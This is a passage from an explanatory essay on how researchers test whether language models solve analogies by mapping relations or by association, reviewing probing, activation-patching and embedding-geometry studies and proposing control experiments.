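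The rest of the task still partly tests mapping. To solve it, a program has to work out that burning, on the grid, means shortening each candle by a fixed amount and revealing the cake behind it, which is part of the mapping. Copying the remaining cells without a mistake is a side demand.

A tester could separate these steps by giving different people, and fresh runs of the model, different versions of the same task:

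| What the solver gets | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|
| The examples alone | Trouble with any of the steps |
| The examples and the source ("candles burning on a cake") | Trouble mapping the source or drawing the grid |
| The complete rule in terms of cells | Trouble drawing the grid |
| The examples and four finished grids to choose from | Trouble with the rule, since there is nothing to draw |

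If a model does well with the complete rule but badly with only the source, it can draw the grids, and its difficulty is probably with the mapping. If it does badly even with the complete rule, its score on the original task is very weak evidence about its ability to draw analogies. People should take all four versions too, because drawing is also a side demand for them and they make slips. In the last version, each wrong grid should follow a plausible but mistaken rule, such as ice melting in cold water, so that the solver can't find the answer just by picking the tidiest picture.

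## Looking for the mapping inside the model

Good controls make it less likely that a model got the right answer by association, but testers can only control for shortcuts they have thought of. Asking the model how it reached the answer doesn't settle the question either, because its account may be inaccurate.

If a model's weights are public, researchers can examine the calculation itself. A language model turns each token into a vector, then updates it in a series of layers, usually several dozen. In each layer, a mechanism called attention passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. The vectors at each layer are the model's internal states, which researchers can record, compare and overwrite.

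### Probing, patching and comparing geometry

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's internal states. For example, researchers could record a model's states as it reads pairs like hot and cold or big and large, then train a probe to tell opposites from synonyms. If the probe also succeeds on new pairs, the states contain information about which relation a pair has.

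A flexible probe may just memorise its training examples. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) checks for this by giving every word a random label, which a probe can learn only by memorising. One probe identified parts of speech with 97.3% accuracy but also got 92.8% of the random labels right. A simpler, linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, so its success is better evidence of what the model's states encode.

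Even if a probe can recover the mapping from a model's internal states, the model may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that states can contain "leftover" information that later steps never use. In controlled tests, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes could recover properties that a model's task didn't require.

Patching tests whether a state affects the answer. Researchers copy it from one run of the model into another and see what changes. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, give this example:

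| | Prompt | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Hot → Cold, Big → Small, Clean → ? | Dirty |
| Disrupted | House → Cold, Eagle → Small, Clean → ? | None, because the examples share no relation |

They took the average output of one attention head, a unit that carries out part of the attention in a layer, on intact prompts and inserted it into a run on a disrupted prompt. The effect of the patch is

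P("Dirty" with the patch) − P("Dirty" without it).

If the probability rises from 5% to 30%, the effect is .25, and the head probably helps to carry the relation.

The third method compares the geometry of two domains, meaning how the model arranges each domain's concepts relative to one another. For example, going from icy to boiling water is more like going from cold to hot water than from cool to warm. If the model arranges Celsius temperatures the same way, the step from 1 to 100 °C should be more like the step from 8 to 55 °C than the step from 15 to 35 °C. The vectors for the water descriptions can be far from those for the Celsius values, as long as the pattern of similarities matches.

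### Where the relation appears

*The Curious Case of Analogies* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) looked for relations inside three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. It used four-term analogies such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", where the answer is George Orwell.

The researchers kept an analogy only if the model could complete both facts when asked directly, as in "The author of 1984 is", so the remaining errors were unlikely to come from missing knowledge. They also dropped any analogy the model could complete without "Jane Austen" or without the whole first pair, which made it unlikely that the model succeeded only by associating *1984* with Orwell. For each model, they sampled 500 analogies it had solved and 500 it had failed.

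The researchers first blocked the end of the prompt from using information from particular words. Blocking "Persuasion" made little difference, but blocking "Jane Austen" or "1984" in the middle to upper layers lowered accuracy noticeably. By those layers, the state at "Jane Austen" apparently held what the model needed from the first pair.

To read the recorded internal state, the researchers used Patchscopes, which inserts a state into a second prompt that gets the model to describe it. Their prompt began with examples such as "Japan is to Tokyo: capital of" and ended with "Persuasion is to x", with the recorded state in place of x. If the model continued with "author of", they counted the relation as present. They used a similar prompt to test for attributes, such as facts about Austen.

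The attributes were present whether or not the model solved the analogy, but the relation was present much less often when the model failed. Lee and colleagues conclude that relational information is a key factor in getting the answer right.

The second prompt makes the relation too easy to find. It names *Persuasion*, so the model could work out "author of" from a state that contained only Jane Austen. However, this should help equally with solved and failed analogies, so it doesn't explain the difference between them. The failed analogies may also have involved harder relations. Comparing solved and failed analogies that use the same relation would test this.

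### Repairing failed analogies

Lee and colleagues then tried to correct the failures for the author, composer and official language relations. They first replaced the opening pair with one from an analogy the model had solved. If the answer was still wrong, they copied the state at the second term ("Jane Austen") into the state at "as", the word that joins the two halves.

| | Failures fixed by a new first pair | Remaining failures fixed by patching | Failures fixed in total |
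|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.6% | 30.5% | 55.3% |
| Gemma-7B | 38.4% | 38.1% | 61.9% |
| Llama-2-13B | 32.3% | 25.9% | 49.8% |

Changing the text of the prompt fixed 38.4% of Gemma's failures. Patching fixed 38.1% of the remaining 61.6%, or about 23% of all its failures.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the models sometimes fail to extract the relation and sometimes extract it but fail to apply it. People usually find applying the relation fairly easy. The patching result supports Lee and colleagues' conclusion, because the patch only moved information that the model had already produced to a place where it was more useful.

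The percentages for patching are probably too high, though, because the researchers tried every combination of layers and reported the best one for each model. With hundreds of combinations, some will correct a few answers by luck. Choosing the layers using half of the failures and testing them on the other half would give a fairer figure.

The patch may also have carried more than the relation. The state at "Jane Austen" could simply make the model more likely to name a writer, and "1984" would then be enough to suggest Orwell. To rule this out, a tester could use two relations with the same kind of answer. "Mozart is to Salzburg as Handel is to" should give Halle, where Handel was born. If the tester patches in the state at "Vienna" from a prompt about where composers died, the answer should change to London. A patch that only made the model more likely to name a city wouldn't produce that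 change.

### Alignment between stories

For longer analogies, Lee and colleagues used 360 questions from StoryAnalogy, keeping only the right answer and the distractor that shares nouns with the source story. They then used a linear probe to predict from the model's internal states whether the input paired the source with the right answer or the distractor. In layers 20 to 30 of Qwen2.5-14B, the probe's accuracy averaged 82.9%, compared with 50% for guessing.

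This is weak evidence that the states represent analogical structure. The distractors were the stories with matching nouns, so a probe could score well just by detecting shared nouns. A better test would add near analogies and far disanalogies, like those in ARN, so that overlap no longer predicts the answer.

The researchers also measured alignment directly. For each token in the source, they found the token in the other story with the most similar state. The two counted as a match only if each was the other's best match. The Mutual Alignment Score is

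MAS = number of mutual matches / number of tokens in the shorter story.

For instance, eight matches between stories of 20 and 25 tokens give a score of .40.

When a model answered correctly, the source aligned better with the right story than with the distractor, especially in the middle layers. When it answered incorrectly, the distractor aligned better in most layers. In one pair of stories, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs", although the words have little in common.

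This measurement comes closest of any in these studies to showing a mapping, because it pairs the parts of two stories one-to-one. But it doesn't test whether the matched words stand in the same relations, and it counts every token, including words like "the". As Khojasteh and colleagues pointed out, StoryAnalogy's right answers often copy the grammar of the source story. This could raise the score without any analogy. Rewording those answers would show how much of the alignment depends on grammar.

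### When a probe beats a prompt

McGovern and colleagues compared what a probe could recover from a model with what the model could do when prompted. In addition to ARN's stories, they used 80 Latin sermons by Augustine, in which an expert had marked parallel phrases such as "health might be wounded" and "life might die". The task was to rank phrases by how closely they paralleled a given one. These are the mean average precision scores, where 1 is a perfect ranking:

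| | Llama 3 1B, probed | Llama 3 1B, prompted | GPT-5.2, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases in sermons | .93 | .18 | .90 |
| Stories from ARN | .35 | .35 | .82 |

McGovern and colleagues interpret the gap between .93 and .18 as a difference between what the small model represents and what it can do. But Augustine's parallel phrases usually stand close together, and a rule based only on the distance between two phrases scored .98.

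The probe could have used position as a clue, because its states came from whole sermons and may have contained information about position. In the prompts, the researchers shuffled the candidates to hide their positions. The probe also learned from labelled examples, while the prompted model seems to have had none. The gap between the probe's results and the prompted model's is therefore poor evidence that the model understood the parallels but couldn't express them.

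On the stories, probing did no better than prompting, and the prompted model scored close to chance. The researchers conclude that the model encodes narrative parallels only weakly. However, the model read each story separately before the probe compared them, so its internal states couldn't contain a mapping between the two. At most, the probe could have detected that both stories had the same message.

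A low score on an analogy test can have at least two causes. If a well-controlled probe finds the relation, the model probably has the information but fails to use it, and a clearer prompt or chain of thought may help. If the probe finds nothing, the information may be missing, or the model may store it in a form the probe can't detect. Neither result is strong evidence about other models, since GPT-5.2 did well on the same stories that the small Llama failed on.

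### Roles without names

A model can map relations between domains only if it can keep a role separate from whoever fills it. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, tested this with short descriptions such as "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol." The tests covered 11 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and 14 kinds of relational problem, including family trees and comparisons of age. Models with more than about ten billion parameters could usually infer that Alice is Carol's grandmother. These models did just as well when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

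In the main experiment, the models also read about a second family, in which Daisy has a daughter Eve, and Eve has a daughter Fiona. The researchers took the states at the first "Eve" and put them in place of those at the first "Beth". They then asked the model about Eve's mother. There were two main possibilities:

- **The state describes Eve as Daisy's daughter.** The model should answer Daisy.
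- **The state links the name Eve to a role.** The role comes from the structure that both families share, so Eve should take Beth's place and the model should answer Alice.

The models favoured Alice. They also treated Carol as Eve's daughter and Alice's granddaughter, although the second sentence still contained Beth's states. A stored list of words alone would not have linked Eve with Carol. Further experiments ruled out simple codes for word position.

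Qin and colleagues also found that a state is roughly a sum,

state(name, role) ≈ name part + role part.

They recorded the models' internal states for Daisy in two prompts, one where she was a grandmother and one where she was a granddaughter, then subtracted one state from the other. The subtraction cancels out her name and leaves the difference between the roles. When they used this difference to adjust the states for Alice and Carol, the models answered as if the two had swapped places. This is the parallelogram from the "king" and "queen" example, but with roles in a newly described family instead of familiar word meanings.

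This is much stronger evidence than a successful probe, because changing the states changed the answers in the predicted way. The main experiment gave similar results in every setting and model where the model could solve the problems at all, and the role swap did so in most of them.

However, the models' family tree wasn't always consistent. Editing a few stored values made a model name Beth as Alice's daughter but Daisy as Beth's mother. The model seems to look up a role from a name in one place and a name from a role in another.

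The experiments also combined prompts only within the same kind of problem. Carrying a role from one family to another is closer to a near analogy than a far one. A tester could try a more distant analogy by taking the role difference from families and applying it to "Alice supervises Beth. Beth supervises Carol." If this made Alice and Carol swap places at work, the model would be using some of the same structure in both domains.

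### The shape of argument and war

Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, compared domains that are far apart. They built a vector for each concept by averaging a model's states on texts that expressed it and subtracting the average on texts that didn't. They then calculated the step between two concepts in the same domain, such as

step = v(boiling water) − v(icy water),

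which removes much of what the two have in common. The last stage was to measure how similar each step was to every other step in its domain, and to check whether the two domains ranked these similarities in the same order.

For 18 descriptions of water and the matching Celsius temperatures, the rank correlation in Gemma-2-2B was .62, where 1 is perfect agreement. Random pairings of the same concepts averaged .31 rather than zero because steps that share an endpoint tend to be similar, and only 5% of the pairings exceeded .41. The two domains therefore had a similar shape, but corresponding steps pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine of .07.

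The researchers tested three of Lakoff and Johnson's metaphors in the same way. For ARGUMENT IS WAR, they paired "attack" with "criticise", "weapon" with "evidence" and "ceasefire" with "agree to disagree". The texts used to compute the vectors used each word literally and avoided phrases like "attack her argument". All three metaphors scored above chance in every layer tested in Gemma, and two models with about 32 billion parameters gave broadly similar results. The result for IDEAS ARE FOOD was fragile, since removing a single unreliable pair made it non-significant in one of Gemma's layers.

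A match in shape doesn't have to come from an analogy. In IMPORTANCE IS SIZE, one list runs from "trivial" to "momentous" and the other from "microscopic" to "colossal", and any two ordered scales might match this way. War and argument both range from hostile to peaceful, but so does sport. If argument matched sport as well as it matched war, the result would be little evidence about ARGUMENT IS WAR in particular. Using literal texts also doesn't undo the model's training, which included many descriptions of people attacking arguments.

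Cowley and colleagues got less clear results from their closest equivalent to Gentner's examples, a comparison of five professions with the same six roles. A doctor corresponds to a lawyer, for example, a patient to a client and a clinic to a law firm. Only 2 of the 10 pairs of professions were clearly above chance in the layer they report in detail. Medicine and law had a correlation of .84, but random pairings did at least as well about 15% of the time. Six roles may be too few for this test. Cowley and colleagues also suggest that the professions are so alike that other similarities hide the shared roles.

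Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, avoided familiar words altogether. They trained a tiny model on two sets of invented entities with the same network of relations. It first memorised the facts, and later learned to name an entity's partner in the other set even for pairs it hadn't seen. The vectors of partners moved closer together before this ability appeared. The model then reached the partner by adding roughly the same vector each time:

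partner ≈ entity + f.

In Gemma 2, partners similarly moved closer together across the layers as the right answer became more likely. These results show that a network of this kind can learn to match entities by their relations. But the two sets matched perfectly, and a special symbol marked when the tiny model should look for a partner. Most real analogies have neither feature. The researchers acknowledge that much of their evidence for the mechanism is correlational.

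### Shared structure that the model may not use

Cowley and colleagues didn't test whether models use the matching shapes when they answer questions. Opiełka and colleagues' results show why such a test matters. They studied four models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using patching to find the attention heads that contributed most to right answers and a comparison of geometry to find the heads that represented a relation, such as "opposite of", most consistently across English, French and multiple-choice questions.

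In all four models, the two lists shared none of their top five heads and at most four of their top twenty. The answers therefore did not come mainly from the most abstract version of the relation.

When a prompt mixed opposites with translations into French, adding the abstract vector for "opposite" made the model more likely to give the English opposite. Vectors from the answer-producing heads had a stronger effect when their source prompts had the same format as the test prompt, but those taken from French prompts pushed the larger models towards French words. A matching geometry may therefore show that a model has an abstract relation available, but patching is needed to test whether that relation affects its answers on a particular task.

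These studies also leave out the strongest models. Lee and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024, and the largest model in any of the experiments had 72 billion parameters. Outside researchers can't inspect the internal states of GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5, although the companies that built them can. Qin and colleagues found that larger models did markedly better on their problems, so a mechanism missing from a small model could well exist in a larger one.

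If a model writes in its chain of thought that the electron corresponds to the planet, it can later use that correspondence from its own text. A tester who examines only the model's states from before the reasoning began could therefore miss the mapping. The tester should also edit the written correspondence and see whether the answer changes with it.

### Evidence that would favour mapping

No single measurement can distinguish mapping from association, but the two make different predictions about what happens when a tester intervenes:

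| Intervention | If the model maps relations | If it follows associations |
|---|---|---|
| Replace familiar names with invented ones | The role parts of the states stay much the same, and so does the answer | The answer becomes less reliable |
| Copy a role from the source into the target | The answer changes to fit that role in the target | The answer doesn't change consistently, or words from the source appear |
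| Change the partner of one element | The other pairs change to fit | Only that pair changes |
| Remove the relation from the states | The model fails at far analogies but still knows the facts about each domain | Little changes |

The third row matters most for systems of relations like the atom. If the tester makes the electron correspond to the sun, a model that maps the whole system should match the nucleus with the planet. In the last row's test, a model that still succeeds after the removal didn't need the information, but a failure doesn't show that the information was important, as *Probing the Probing Paradigm* explains. The removal may have damaged something else.

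A model might also use both mechanisms. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, conjectures that large models contain several mechanisms for the same task, and that the most influential one determines the answer. Testers should therefore look inside the model on items like the hardest ones in ARN, where the two mechanisms would give different answers.

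The invented dorb, which becomes more florn as glims settle on it, would suit such a test. One prompt uses the lawn path as the source, where the grass grows back if people stay away, and another uses a stone staircase, which stays worn. Both prompts then give the same description of the dorb, so any difference between the model's internal states at "dorb" must come from the source. The tester copies those states from the staircase prompt into the lawn prompt and asks what happens to a dorb without glims. If the answer changes from "it becomes less florn" to "it stays florn", the model has already carried the relation over to the dorb.

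If the patch doesn't change the answer, the model may still be able to map the two domains. Qin and colleagues found that models mostly stored relationships as separate links and combined them only when a question required it. Such a model could read about the path and the dorb without connecting them until the tester asks about the glims. So the tester should repeat the patch at the words of the question before concluding that the model has no mapping.
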